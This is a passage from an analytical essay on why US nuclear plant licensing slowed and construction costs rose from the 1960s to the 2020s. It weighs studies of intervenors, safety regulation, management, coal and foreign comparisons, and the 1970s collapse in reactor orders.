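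None of the four concerned reactor safety. The boards dismissed every objection about accidents, ruling that it challenged the agency's general rules, which a board could not change in a single case. Yet these objections were associated with the longest delays.

The estimates are rough. The range within two standard errors is about 4 to 18 months for accident objections, and the estimate for environmental reviews is barely distinguishable from zero. In her thesis, Cohen used a slightly different equation, which also accounted for how many types of objection each case involved, and estimated the delay for accident objections at 18.3 months instead of 11.2. Intervenors may also have raised these objections mostly against plants with awkward sites or unusual designs, which the staff would have reviewed slowly anyway.

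Objections also explain less than half of the overall slowdown. In Cohen's equation, an unopposed application took 15.1 months if the utility filed it in 1966 and 13.7 months longer if it filed in 1970. That increase is more than half of the actual rise in the average for all cases, which was about 25 months between those years. Among the 1970 applications that Cohen describes, the five uncontested ones took 30 months on average and the six contested ones took 40.

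### Opponents, officials or doubts about safety

Cohen argues strongly against blaming the intervenors' tactics. If intervenors had been using legal maneuvers to hold up plants, cases with procedural objections should have taken longer. Cohen found no sign that these objections added any delay, though intervenors with enough money for a full challenge raised them 94 percent of the time.

Cohen's claim that the regulators were unsure about safety is more of an inference. The boards could have excluded arguments about accidents from the start, but they let intervenors present them and discussed them at length before ruling them out. She takes this as a sign that the agency was not confident in its own rules. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, during the debate over licensing reform, made that lack of confidence look justified.

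Environmental objections added about half as much time to licensing as accident objections did. This suggests that the boards' fear of being overturned in court was not the main cause of the delays, although the estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. Courts reviewed the agency's environmental decisions almost continually but generally deferred to it on safety, so if that fear had been the main cause, environmental objections should have been associated with the longest delays.

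Ehrlich found that intervenors played a larger role. He studied 24 projects that received permits in the mid-1970s and took, on average, 10 months longer than the regulator's 21-month target. He estimated that disputes over safety and environmental standards caused about six months of delay, and that public participation also caused about six. The two overlap because an intervenor could delay a plant by getting the staff to look harder at its safety. Cohen also concludes in her thesis that public participation had a major effect on licensing. Her findings are consistent if intervenors caused delay mainly when they raised questions that the staff could not easily answer.

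Inefficiency caused some of the delay. The Comptroller General, the head of the government's audit office, investigated the application for the Hartsville plants in Tennessee, which private groups did not contest. The licensing process took 32 months, and the Comptroller General considered about seven of them unnecessary. The agency spent 57 days checking that the application was complete, although its own rules allowed about 30, and then took 33 days to publish a short notice. The hearing began about three months late. A court decision that suspended all permits for three months also contributed to the delay. For Forked River in New Jersey, the agency took 26 months just to assemble a licensing board. Cohen's statement that the long process was "not an artifact of bureaucracy and red tape" is too strong for cases like these.

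State governments also slowed some plants down. Benson counted the documents each state filed in licensing cases. An increase of one standard deviation in filings was associated with a wait about 10 percent longer for a construction permit and 9 percent longer for an operating license. States took little part in construction-permit cases but filed an average of 28 documents in operating-license cases. From the 1970s, liberal states filed many more of these documents than conservative ones, which suggests that politics affected where opposition was strongest.

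### What a month's delay cost

A utility waiting for a permit paid interest on the money it had already spent, and if the plant was late, it might also have to buy electricity elsewhere. Estimates of the total cost differed widely.

| Source | Cost of one month's delay in getting a permit |
|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, as cited by Cohen | $3.6 million, about 0.33% of the construction bill |
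| Congressional Budget Office, Ehrlich's headline figure | $8.9 million |
| Cohen's thesis | about 0.8% of the plant's cost |
| Mooz | probably no significant effect |

The first two figures come from the same study. Cohen describes the lower one, $3.6 million, as the real cost and says the study also added inflation. The lower figure is better for judging the burden of licensing, because a general rise in prices does not make a plant more expensive in real terms.

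Cohen's own estimate comes from comparing the costs of plants that waited for different lengths of time. If it is right, the 25 months added to the wait between 1966 and 1970 would have raised costs by about 22 percent, compared with 8 percent at the budget office's rate. But two standard errors either way give a range from almost nothing to about 1.7 percent a month. Only about a third of the plants in the sample were finished, so most of the cost figures were the utilities' forecasts, which had often been wrong.

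Mooz (1978), who analyzed 39 reactors for the RAND Corporation, disagreed. He wrote that the time taken to get a permit "is probably not a significant determinant of plant costs". Cohen objected that his price index partly reflected the cost of nuclear plants themselves, so adjusting for inflation with it could have removed some of the increase he was trying to explain. She based her index on the prices of cement, lumber, steel and skilled labor instead. Her index was the better choice, but the low end of her own range is still close to Mooz's conclusion.

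The budget office's figure seems the most reliable of the four, because it is a sum of known expenses and does not depend on comparing very different plants. It is probably somewhat low, since it leaves out costs such as broken contracts with suppliers and skilled workers. The effect of safety rules on construction costs is a larger question, because permit delays mostly came before the expensive work began.

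### Rules that changed during construction

Ehrlich estimated that a month's delay cost $10.6 million during construction and $8.9 million before the permit was issued. During construction, the utility had much more borrowed money tied up in the plant. A new rule could also force it to redo finished work, and these estimates do not seem to include that expense.

Slow licensing is easier to plan for if the rules stay the same. If every permit takes three years, a utility can apply three years earlier and spend little in the meantime. It has to forecast electricity demand further ahead, which is a drawback, but it knows what the regulator will require. If the rules may change after work has started, applying earlier doesn't help. A longer project is more exposed, because the rules have more time to change before it is finished.

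American utilities faced both problems in the 1970s, and the length of the wait was also hard to predict. The standard deviation of waiting times rose from 4.7 months for utilities that applied in 1966 to 21.6 months for those that applied in 1971.

The best-known change concerned emergency core cooling, the backup system meant to keep a reactor from melting if its normal cooling fails. In January 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC opened hearings on whether its standards were good enough. The hearings lasted about 18 months, produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony, and included claims that the AEC had silenced doubters on its staff. The agency then adopted new criteria and, unusually, applied them to reactors that already had licenses. According to Cohen, the owner of Indian Point 1 in New York shut the plant down rather than install an expensive new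 cooling system.

The change also affected plants that were waiting for permits. Cohen describes four applications from 1972, three of which took 18 to 24 months. The fourth, for Duke Power's Catawba plant, took 35 months. It fell between the old and new cooling criteria, and the company eventually received an exemption. Opponents raised other issues in the same case, so the new criteria may not have caused all the extra delay.

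Benson measured the pace of change by counting regulatory guides, documents in which the agency's staff explained how a utility could satisfy the rules. The first appeared in November 1970. The staff issued 36 new guides on the design and construction of nuclear plants in 1973 and revised 30 in 1978. The numbers were much lower after 1979. These counts probably overstate how much the rules changed, because the guides were not binding and many of the early ones may have explained requirements that already existed. But a utility designing a plant in the mid-1970s had to keep up with advice that changed every few weeks.

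The agency required changes to plants it had already approved, which critics called "ratcheting". It did have a test meant to prevent trivial changes, under which each change had to bring "substantial additional protection".

Researchers disagreed about how much delay the changes caused. Golay and Saragossi found in *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices upon light water reactor economics* (1978) that redesigns and rework ordered by the regulator caused about half of all construction delay, or 15 months per plant. Ehrlich looked at 84 reactors under construction, which were 26 months late on average, and attributed only about two of those months to the regulator. More than a quarter of the delay came from utilities that had lowered their forecasts of demand.

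Golay and Saragossi relied partly on a survey of utilities, which had a reason to blame the government. Ehrlich used the explanations recorded in the regulator's monthly reports and followed up with phone calls. He acknowledges that those reports might list a late part as a supply problem even if it was late because a new rule had changed its design. The true figure is probably between 2 and 15 months, but neither study provides enough evidence to narrow that range much.

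Golay and Saragossi considered the frequent changes an inevitable result of how the industry had chosen to commercialize reactors, and did not conclude that the regulator was inefficient. Utilities had ordered dozens of large plants before anyone had much experience running one, so problems came to light when many plants were already under construction.

One proposed remedy was for the regulator to approve standard designs in advance. Ehrlich estimated that this could shorten the safety review by 12 to 18 months, but only if the regulator stopped ordering changes to plants already built. Cohen opposed this because it would have made acting on new knowledge harder. She also noted that one group of standardized plants was taking about as long to license as the others. Standard designs could not settle the arguments about whether the agency's standards were strict enough.

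### Longer reviews and fewer incidents

When Cohen wrote, almost nobody had data on whether longer reviews made reactors safer. Benson tested this with the reports that plants must file when something goes wrong, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system failure. His data covered 115 reactors from 1984, when uniform reporting rules took effect, to 2020.

An operating-license review that took 1 percent longer was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reported incidents a month at the reactor. The average review lasted 21 months for licenses issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it. Benson estimates that an increase of that size is associated with 42 percent fewer reported incidents.

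Benson compared reactors in the same year of operation and accounted for their age, their size, their builders' experience, and state politics. The estimate stayed between 0.27 and 0.51 percent under several other sets of assumptions.

But as Benson says, this does not prove that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Nobody assigned reactors to long or short reviews at random, and the length of an operating-license review depends on more than how carefully the staff examine a plant. The regulator timed its decision to match the end of construction, so a utility that built slowly also had a long review. Two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee had extremely long reviews because their owner had suspended construction. If utilities that built slowly also built or ran their plants more carefully, those plants would have had fewer incidents even without extra scrutiny from the regulator. Benson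 found about the same effect after accounting for construction time and cost, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Benson's estimate could also understate the benefit. If the staff spent longest on badly built plants, then without the extra scrutiny those plants would probably have had more incidents than others. The reports also cover mostly minor events, so they provide little evidence about the risk of a serious accident, the subject of the longest disputes.

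Benson found no connection between incidents and either how long a utility had waited for its construction permit or how many documents the state had filed. He doubts that the states' objections improved safety, because many were about whether people could evacuate the area and not about the plant itself. The finding on construction permits is harder to interpret because many of the most important safety changes, including the new rules on emergency cooling, applied to every reactor, so comparing reactors cannot show whether those changes helped.

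## How much of the rise in reactor costs came from safety rules

Permit delays explain only a small part of the rise in reactor costs, since they added roughly 8 percent to construction costs that rose several times over. *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff, 1985) put the cost of a typical large reactor at $150–200 million in the early 1970s and $3 billion in 1985. That is roughly a sixfold rise after inflation, with interest during construction included.

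Overnight cost, which leaves out interest, also rose steeply. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied 107 American reactors to see whether builders had got cheaper with practice. They used the standard equation for such questions, the experience curve:

C = C₀ xᵇ

The model is C = C₀xᵇ, where C is the cost per unit of generating capacity, x is all the capacity built so far, and C₀ and b are constants estimated from the data. Each time x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2ᵇ. In most industries b is negative, so costs fall as capacity grows. For American reactors b was about 1.1, so costs rose by 115 percent with each doubling.

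Design changes explain only part of the rise in costs. Costs also rose within each of the four most common reactor designs, by 31 to 94 percent per doubling of capacity, according to an earlier version of the analysis in Eash-Gates's 2019 thesis, *Modeling barriers to cost change in solar and nuclear energy technologies*. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. But only the reactor was standard, and the rest of the plant could differ from site to site. The experience curve also cannot show why costs rose, because capacity grew during the same years that the rules tightened.

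### Bernard Cohen's fourfold increase

The best-known high estimate comes from Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power (not the Cohen who studied licensing). In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), he argued that tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. He reasoned that the real cost of a plant's labor and materials had roughly doubled during the 1970s, and that longer construction had roughly doubled the final bill again.

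Some evidence supports the first doubling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade group, estimated that new requirements in the 1970s had about doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a think-tank essay, quotes this figure but also cites an Oak Ridge estimate that the quantity of materials grew by only 25 to 50 percent. Labor must therefore have accounted for most of any doubling, and both poor management and new rules can increase the labor needed.

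The second doubling is about the right size too. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite figures showing that interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would have cost about $1.5 billion in the first case and $2.9 billion in the second, nearly twice as much. But Cohen's calculation attributes the whole increase to regulation, even though interest depends on the interest rate as well as the length of construction, and rates rose sharply with inflation in the 1970s.

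Komanoff doubted that faster construction really saved money. He pointed out that at an interest rate of 10 percent, customers are no worse off paying $3.3 billion next year than $3.0 billion today. This is correct about the payment, but it leaves out the year of electricity that customers lose. Delay therefore does cost them something, though probably less than the growth in the interest bill suggests.

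Cohen's fourfold increase in real costs is therefore best read as an upper estimate of regulation's effect, because attributing the whole increase to regulation means assuming that it caused all the extra labor, materials and time.

### Regressions from around 1980

Economists tried to separate the causes with regressions, comparing the costs of plants that differed in size, location, equipment and date. IFP cites a 1980 study, apparently by Paik and Schriver, which found that regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, had raised plant costs by 176 percent and labor requirements by 137 percent.

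Other studies looked at several causes together, and Canterbery's *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform* reviews the main ones. Mooz, who doubted that permit delays mattered much, found that costs varied by region, that cooling towers made plants more expensive, and that experienced builders had lower costs. Komanoff found that doubling a plant's size cut its overnight cost per unit of capacity by 13 percent, while Cantor and Hewlett put the saving at 47 percent. In both studies, larger plants took longer to build, which offset much of the saving.

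These regressions can estimate the effect of a cooling tower on cost because some plants had one and others did not. Federal safety rules applied to every plant at once, so the regressions cannot isolate their effect in the same way. Studies usually included the date of each plant instead and treated the rise in cost over time as the effect of regulation.

A time trend captures everything that changed from year to year. Suppose the real cost of otherwise identical plants rises by 14 percent a year, the average that Komanoff gives for the period after the early 1970s. New rules might account for 10 points of this and inexperienced utilities and shortages of skilled workers for the other 4, or the split might be reversed. The regression gives a trend of 14 percent in both cases.

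Counting the rules does not separate their effect from that of other changes over the same years, because the number of regulatory guides rose almost in step with time, from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Canterbery also describes a study by Radlauer, Bauman and Chapel, which found that costs shifted upward after 1971 and attributed this to an abrupt change in regulation. Like Baily's equation for drugs, the study counts every other change after that date as an effect of regulation.

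Some economists attributed rising reactor costs to longer construction times. Zimmerman, for example, found that costs rose in proportion to construction time. But construction can take a long time because the regulator keeps changing the requirements or because the contractor keeps making mistakes. Canterbery notes that if workers must tear out and rebuild poor work, the added cost may be due more to management than to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

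### Coal plants as a comparison

Coal plants provide a better check than a time trend because utilities built them in the same years as reactors, with the same general inflation and many of the same kinds of workers. They can serve as a comparison group, as Britain did in the study of drug regulation.

The table shows Komanoff's comparison of how much a nuclear plant cost per unit of capacity relative to a coal plant finished at about the same time.

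| Plants finished in | Nuclear cost divided by coal cost |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 1.05 |
| 1978 | 1.5 |
| 1980s | 2.0–2.5 |

Between 1971 and the 1980s, nuclear plants became about twice as expensive relative to coal plants (a factor of 1.9 to 2.4). General construction problems cannot explain this, since they would have raised the cost of coal plants too.

The comparison may understate the effect of nuclear rules, because coal plants had to meet new rules too, and Komanoff's later coal figures include expensive equipment for removing sulfur dioxide. It may also overstate the effect, because reactors, unlike coal plants, were a young technology, and utilities had increased their size quickly. Komanoff blamed a combination of stricter safety requirements and managers who could not adapt to them. The factor of about 2 therefore includes everything particular to nuclear construction, and regulation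 was probably a large part of that.

### Where the money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues analyzed the cost of one model plant rather than comparing many plants. They used a federal database that the engineering firm United Engineers & Constructors had compiled. The model plant had a common Westinghouse reactor, and its design stayed nominally the same from 1976 to 1987. They divided its overnight cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine, the containment building and engineering services, and calculated how much each contributed to the total rise.

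They found that 72 percent of the rise came from indirect costs, meaning expenses that support construction but are not part of the physical plant. The largest were engineering and planning at the head office, supervision at the site, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The other 28 percent came from the equipment, materials and labor that went directly into the plant.

Other figures from United Engineers, cited by IFP, fit this pattern. From 1976 to 1988, labor costs rose 18.7 percent a year and material costs 7.7 percent, while general inflation was 5.5 percent. After inflation, labor costs roughly quadrupled over those twelve years and material costs rose about 28 percent.

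Cost accounts show what a utility paid for but not why it had to pay. Safety rules could easily have raised indirect costs. When workers at the Diablo Canyon plant in California found two components in each other's way, they had to record the problem, send it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing before moving either one. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. Quality requirements also added to direct costs. By one estimate that IFP cites, they make up 23 percent of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent of the cost of structural steel.

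United Engineers attributed most of the increase to regulation, specifically to "accountability type requirements" such as regulatory reviews, inspections, testing and design checks (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*). The firm had detailed knowledge of the costs, but as a builder of nuclear plants it also had an interest in blaming the rules. Its 1988 report also listed other causes, including designs that were not ready when construction began and low worker morale, though the firm considered these partly a result of the regulation.

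Some indirect costs had nothing to do with safety, and safety rules caused some of the direct costs, so the 72 percent figure is not an estimate of regulation's share of the rise in costs.

### A model of the containment building

To get closer to the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled one part of the plant in detail. They chose the containment building, the thick shell of steel and concrete that is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. It has a simple shape, and public drawings give its dimensions, so they could calculate its cost from basic quantities:

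cost = Σ (V / Q) × (f p + w / v)

The sum is over the building's main structures. V is the volume of a structure, and Q is the plant's electrical output. Inside the second pair of brackets, f p is the cost of material per unit of volume, where p is the material's price and f is the fraction of the structure made of it. The last term, w / v, is the cost of labor per unit of volume, where w is the hourly wage and v is the volume one worker installs in an hour. If workers install half as much concrete per hour, its labor cost doubles even if the design and the wage stay the same.

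The model then calculates how much each quantity contributed to the rise in cost. Because the quantities multiply, it divides the increase on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a wall becomes twice as thick and work on it becomes half as fast, its labor cost quadruples, and the model attributes half the increase to each change.

According to Eash-Gates's thesis, the real direct cost of the building rose by 25 percent from 1976 to 1987 and by another 61 percent from 1987 to 2017, so it about doubled. The causes differed between the two periods. In the first, the design did not change, but workers installed concrete 50 percent more slowly and steel 40 percent more slowly. Productivity in American construction overall fell much less. The largest drop in the nuclear figures came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. That timing suggests regulation was responsible, but the figures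 come from successive estimates for a model plant, so a change in the estimators' assumptions could also have caused the drop.

In the second period, most of the increase came from Westinghouse's new AP1000 design. It relies on natural air flow to cool the building in an emergency, so that operators have less to do. To let air through, Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to stand on its own, and the steel became five times as thick.

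### What the 30 percent covers

Finally, Eash-Gates and colleagues assigned each change to a broader cause. They classed redesigns as research and development, and disruption by NRC inspectors and other safety staff at the site as "process interference, safety." They used "worsening despite doing" for declines in workers' performance for other reasons, such as low morale or missing tools. They classed wages and the prices of concrete and reinforcing bars as outside causes.

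Research and development accounted for roughly 30 percent of the rise in the building's cost, and the two kinds of problem at the site accounted for roughly 70 percent. Safety interference, which is part of that 70 percent, accounted for about 30 percent of the total rise. The common claim that regulation caused 30 percent of the increase in nuclear costs comes from the figure for safety interference.

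The estimate is much narrower than that claim. It covers only the direct cost of the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The researchers' accepted manuscript and a conference summary by Eash-Gates and colleagues both give the period of the containment study as 1976–2017. About four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, when American companies built very few reactors. IFP instead applies the 30 percent to whole plants and to 1976–1988. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Costs* describes it as a share of the fall in productivity, but in the manuscript it is a share of the rise in cost.

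The 30 percent also leaves out some effects of safety rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded more documentation, and companies set up quality programs that slowed the work. Eash-Gates and colleagues classify this slowdown under research and development. They also acknowledge that rules may have contributed indirectly to low morale and similar problems. The AP1000's new cooling system was partly a safety measure, and the NRC later made Westinghouse strengthen the surrounding structure to withstand an airliner crash.

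The share of the cost increase attributed to safety depends heavily on classification. Eash-Gates's thesis divided research and development into work on performance and work on safety, and counted only the latter toward the safety share. This raised the share from about 30 percent to 54 percent for the whole period. It was 88 percent for 1976–1987 and 45 percent for 1987–2017.

The wider definition seems better for estimating the total effect of safety requirements, because a rule that forces a redesign raises costs just as an inspection does. But it includes safety features that Westinghouse chose to add, and dividing costs between categories takes judgment. For instance, the thesis split the effect of thicker walls equally between performance and safety because the new design served both purposes. A reasonable estimate is that safety requirements caused about a third to a half of the rise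 in the containment building's cost over the whole period, and a larger share before 1987. The study gives no comparable figure for the rest of the plant.

### Different costs under the same rules

Plants that utilities built under the same rules differed considerably in cost, so regulation alone did not determine costs. Bernard Cohen used the federal database to compare 1987 labor costs for typical nuclear plants, the best-run nuclear plants and coal plants.

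| Labor cost, 1987 dollars per kilowatt | Typical nuclear plant | Best nuclear plants | Coal plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 410 | 170 | 56 |
| Field supervision | 320 | 65 | 50 |
| All other labor costs | 790 | 425 | 414 |
| Total | 1,520 | 660 | 520 |

Labor for the typical plant cost 2.3 times as much as for the best plants, which cost only about 27 percent more than a coal plant. Cohen blamed the gap mainly on "regulatory turbulence", meaning rules that changed during construction. Some projects may have finished most of their work before a major change by luck. But all of these plants had to meet the requirements of the 1980s, so the requirements alone did not make the typical plant's labor costs inevitable.

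According to IFP, a survey from around 1980 found that construction workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and 5.75 hours redoing work. New safety rules are an obvious cause of rework, but rework took only about half as much time as waiting for materials and tools. Design changes may also have caused some of that waiting, because a changed design can require parts that nobody has ordered.

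Forsyth and colleagues estimated how much each party contributed to the extra cost and delay of a typical plant compared with a well-run one. In their model, the well-run plant has an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and takes 72 months to build, while the typical one costs $2.53 billion and takes 98 months. Including interest, the typical plant costs $1.31 billion more. They attributed 22 percent of the extra cost and 13 percent of the delay to the regulator. They attributed 41 percent of the extra cost to designers and managers, 26 percent to construction contractors and 11 percent to equipment suppliers.

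This estimate is more an illustration than a measurement, because Forsyth and colleagues assumed how competent the designers and contractors were and attributed the rework caused by unfinished designs to the regulator. When they assumed that contractors were only moderately competent, the contractors' share rose from 26 to 38 percent. They also started from a plant that already met the rules of the 1980s, so the 22 percent covers the regulator's part in projects going wrong but not the cost of meeting the rules when everything went well.

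It may be impossible to divide the cost cleanly between regulation and management. Suppose a new rule costs a competent utility $100 million and an incompetent one $300 million, because the second has to redo more work. For the second utility, removing the rule would save $300 million, and better management would save $200 million. These savings add up to more than the $300 million cost because $200 million of it required both the rule and poor management. So two studies can both be right when one attributes nearly all of a cost overrun to regulation and the other attributes most of it to management.

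Reactors seem to have cost less to build when utilities managed construction themselves. The Energy Information Administration, in a study that Forsyth and colleagues cite, found that overnight costs were 35 percent lower for these plants. Only experienced utilities may have been willing to manage construction, so their experience may explain part of the difference. Komanoff had found higher costs for utilities that both designed and built their plants, but he had only six examples.

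The part of the cost increase that came from regulation was not necessarily wasted. Canterbery argues that stricter rules made utilities pay for risks that the public would otherwise have borne. Early safety standards had missed some of these risks. According to IFP, designers had not considered earthquakes before a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault, and regulators had no tornado standard until someone applied to build in a tornado-prone area.

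### The dispute over other countries

Reactor costs abroad offer another way to estimate what American reactors would have cost under different rules. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Their data covered 58 percent of the world's reactors, compared with 26 percent in earlier studies. They found that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries at some times. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

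Lang's analysis, summarized in Eash-Gates's thesis, fitted experience curves to the same data. After the early years, costs rose by 102 percent with each doubling of capacity in the United States, but by only 23 percent with each doubling worldwide.

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected to both the data and the conclusion. They said that costs without interest are misleading for plants that take a decade to build. They also argued that small demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, whose costs fell, are weak evidence about large modern plants. From the 1970s on, costs rose in almost every country in the study, with South Korea the only clear exception. A second reply, by Gilbert and colleagues, focused on cost overruns and financial risk.

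In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) defended leaving interest out of their original study. They argued that interest rates and financial arrangements differ so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction costs. They also accused their critics of confusing a rise in actual costs with a gap between forecast and actual costs. A plant can cost far more than its owner predicted even if plants in general are not getting more expensive.

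Lovering and colleagues are right to exclude interest if the aim is to compare what it took to build the plants. But the resulting measure, overnight cost, leaves out much of the harm from delay, so it shows only part of the effect of regulation. Koomey and colleagues have the stronger case on the trend. If costs rose in nearly every country after 1970, the American increase was unusual mainly in its size.

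### What France and South Korea show

France built its reactors in standard series for a state-owned utility, and its costs rose less than those in the United States. Koomey and colleagues say the French rise is understated because the official figures that Lovering and colleagues used put overnight costs at €73 billion instead of €83 billion. An error of that size, about 14 percent, would not make the French rise as steep as the American one unless most of the error was in the figures for later plants.

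South Korea reported a steady fall in reactor costs. The figures come from its nuclear utility, and no independent body has audited them. If they are accurate, they show that a country can build large modern reactors more cheaply over time, but not that lighter safety rules were the reason.

No country offers as good a comparison for reactors as Britain did for drugs. France and South Korea differed from the United States in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of safety rules on costs. In each, one large buyer ordered similar plants year after year, and the state planned the program. American utilities ordered from several vendors and hired many different firms to design and manage construction.

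France's experience also suggests that the American increase had causes other than American regulation. Each new series of French reactors cost more than the one before, even with a single buyer and standard designs. Nordhaus, who favors reforming nuclear regulation, argues in a later essay that safety requirements were the common cause of the increases in both countries. The newest French design, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as earlier reactors. If Nordhaus is right, a comparison with France understates the effect of safety rules because France had costly rules too.

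Nordhaus also uses the American data to argue that costs rose in two steps, each after a change in regulation. Reactors completed under the rules that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterward had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it.

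The second comparison almost certainly exaggerates the effect of the accident. Slow projects were more likely to still be under construction in 1979, so the later group included many plants that were already in trouble. Costs were also rising before the accident, and at 14 percent a year they would reach 2.8 times their starting level in about eight years without any sudden change. IFP cites an estimate that the safety changes required after the accident added only 10 percent to a new plant's labor costs and 15 percent to its materials costs. Making the same changes to a half-built plant would have cost more, but not enough for the required equipment alone to explain a 2.8-fold increase.

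### Costs in the 2020s

The gap between countries is still large. China, South Korea, India and Russia consistently build reactors for less than $3,000 per kilowatt, according to the MIT Climate Portal. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $15,700 per kilowatt, but that figure includes financing and comes from a single troubled project. A fairer comparison is the Energy Information Administration's 2025 estimate for a new large American reactor, an overnight cost (which excludes financing) of $7,821 per kilowatt. This is still at least 2.6 times the cost in those four countries.

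China has also kept building. It had no nuclear power before 1993, but by 2025 its reactors generated 62 percent as much electricity as American ones, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* American output has barely changed since 2006.

Wages could explain much of the cost difference with China and India. Labor made up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical American plant in 1987. If wages in another country were a third of American wages, the same plant would cost about 44 percent less there, even with the same rules and working hours. That would reduce $7,821 to about $4,300. Wages are a less convincing explanation for South Korea, where they are much higher. Productivity also matters. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume.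 They suggest that gaps in skills and training, along with extra quality checks, contributed to the slow work.

### The estimates side by side

The estimates in the table differ mainly because they measure different things. The highest count nearly all of the real increase as a result of regulation, while the lowest count only direct interference or mistakes under rules already in force. For whole plants in the 1970s and 1980s, the comparison with coal and the evidence on lost productivity make it likely that safety rules caused a substantial part of the increase. No study has measured that part well enough to give a single percentage, or a cost multiple as reliable as the estimate of about 2 for drugs.

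| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Cohen | Whole plant, including the cost of longer construction | 1970s | Regulation multiplied costs by 4 |
| 1980 study cited by IFP | Whole plant | Late 1960s to mid-1970s | Regulation multiplied costs by about 2.8 |
| Komanoff | Nuclear cost relative to coal | 1971 to the 1980s | Ratio rose by a factor of 1.9–2.4, with no separate share for regulation |
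| Nordhaus | Overnight cost of reactors finished before and after Three Mile Island | 1970s to 1990s | 2.8 times higher afterward, with no separate share for regulation |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Direct cost of the containment building | 1976–2017 | About 30% of the rise from direct safety interference |
| Eash-Gates | Same building, with safety-related redesign included | 1976–2017 | 54% of the rise (88% in 1976–1987) |
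| Forsyth and colleagues | Gap between a well-run and a typical plant in a model | Plants entering service in 1987 | Regulator caused 22% of the extra cost |

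## Whether regulation ended US reactor orders

American utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974, 13 from 1975 to 1978 and none after that. Orders collapsed about four years before the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for the collapse. Safety rules had become stricter by 1975 and could have caused it, but utilities in those years also faced weak demand for electricity, expensive credit and competition from coal.

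### Orders, cancellations and completions

The table gives yearly counts from the Energy Information Administration. A full-power license meant that a reactor was complete and could run commercially.

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled | Received full-power license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–71 | 138 | 0 | 28 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
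| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 41 |
| Total | 259 | 124 | 132 |

Utilities had made 53 of the 124 cancellations, or 43 percent, by the end of 1978. Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013) similarly puts the share cancelled before the Three Mile Island accident at 40 percent. A longer 2011 post on Koomey's website sets out their data on when reactors received construction permits and when utilities finished, cancelled or closed them. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so the last order that led to a working plant came more than five years before the accident.

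The accident may still have led utilities to cancel a larger share of their remaining projects. At the end of 1974 they had 166 unfinished reactors on order, and over the next four years they cancelled about 9 a year. At the end of 1978 they had 125, and over the next six years they cancelled 10 a year. The share cancelled each year rose from about 6 percent to 8 percent. Other pressures on utilities also grew after 1978, so the accident probably caused only part of this fairly small increase.

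Regulation also seems to have slowed plants already under construction. For reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, the shortest construction time stayed at around five years. It rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and 1974, then fell again. Koomey and Hultman suggest that the 1973 and 1974 plants were far enough along in 1979 for new rules to require expensive rework, while later ones were easier to change. They call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

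Poberejsky and Gex (2024) hold the opposite view, that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. The accident can't have caused a fall in orders that had already happened, but it might have prevented a recovery. In *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (January 1978), Montgomery and Quirk considered it an open question whether orders had ended for good or were in a temporary slump. Orders had recovered from a slump before, falling from 29 in 1967 to 9 in 1969 and then climbing to a record 42 in 1973.

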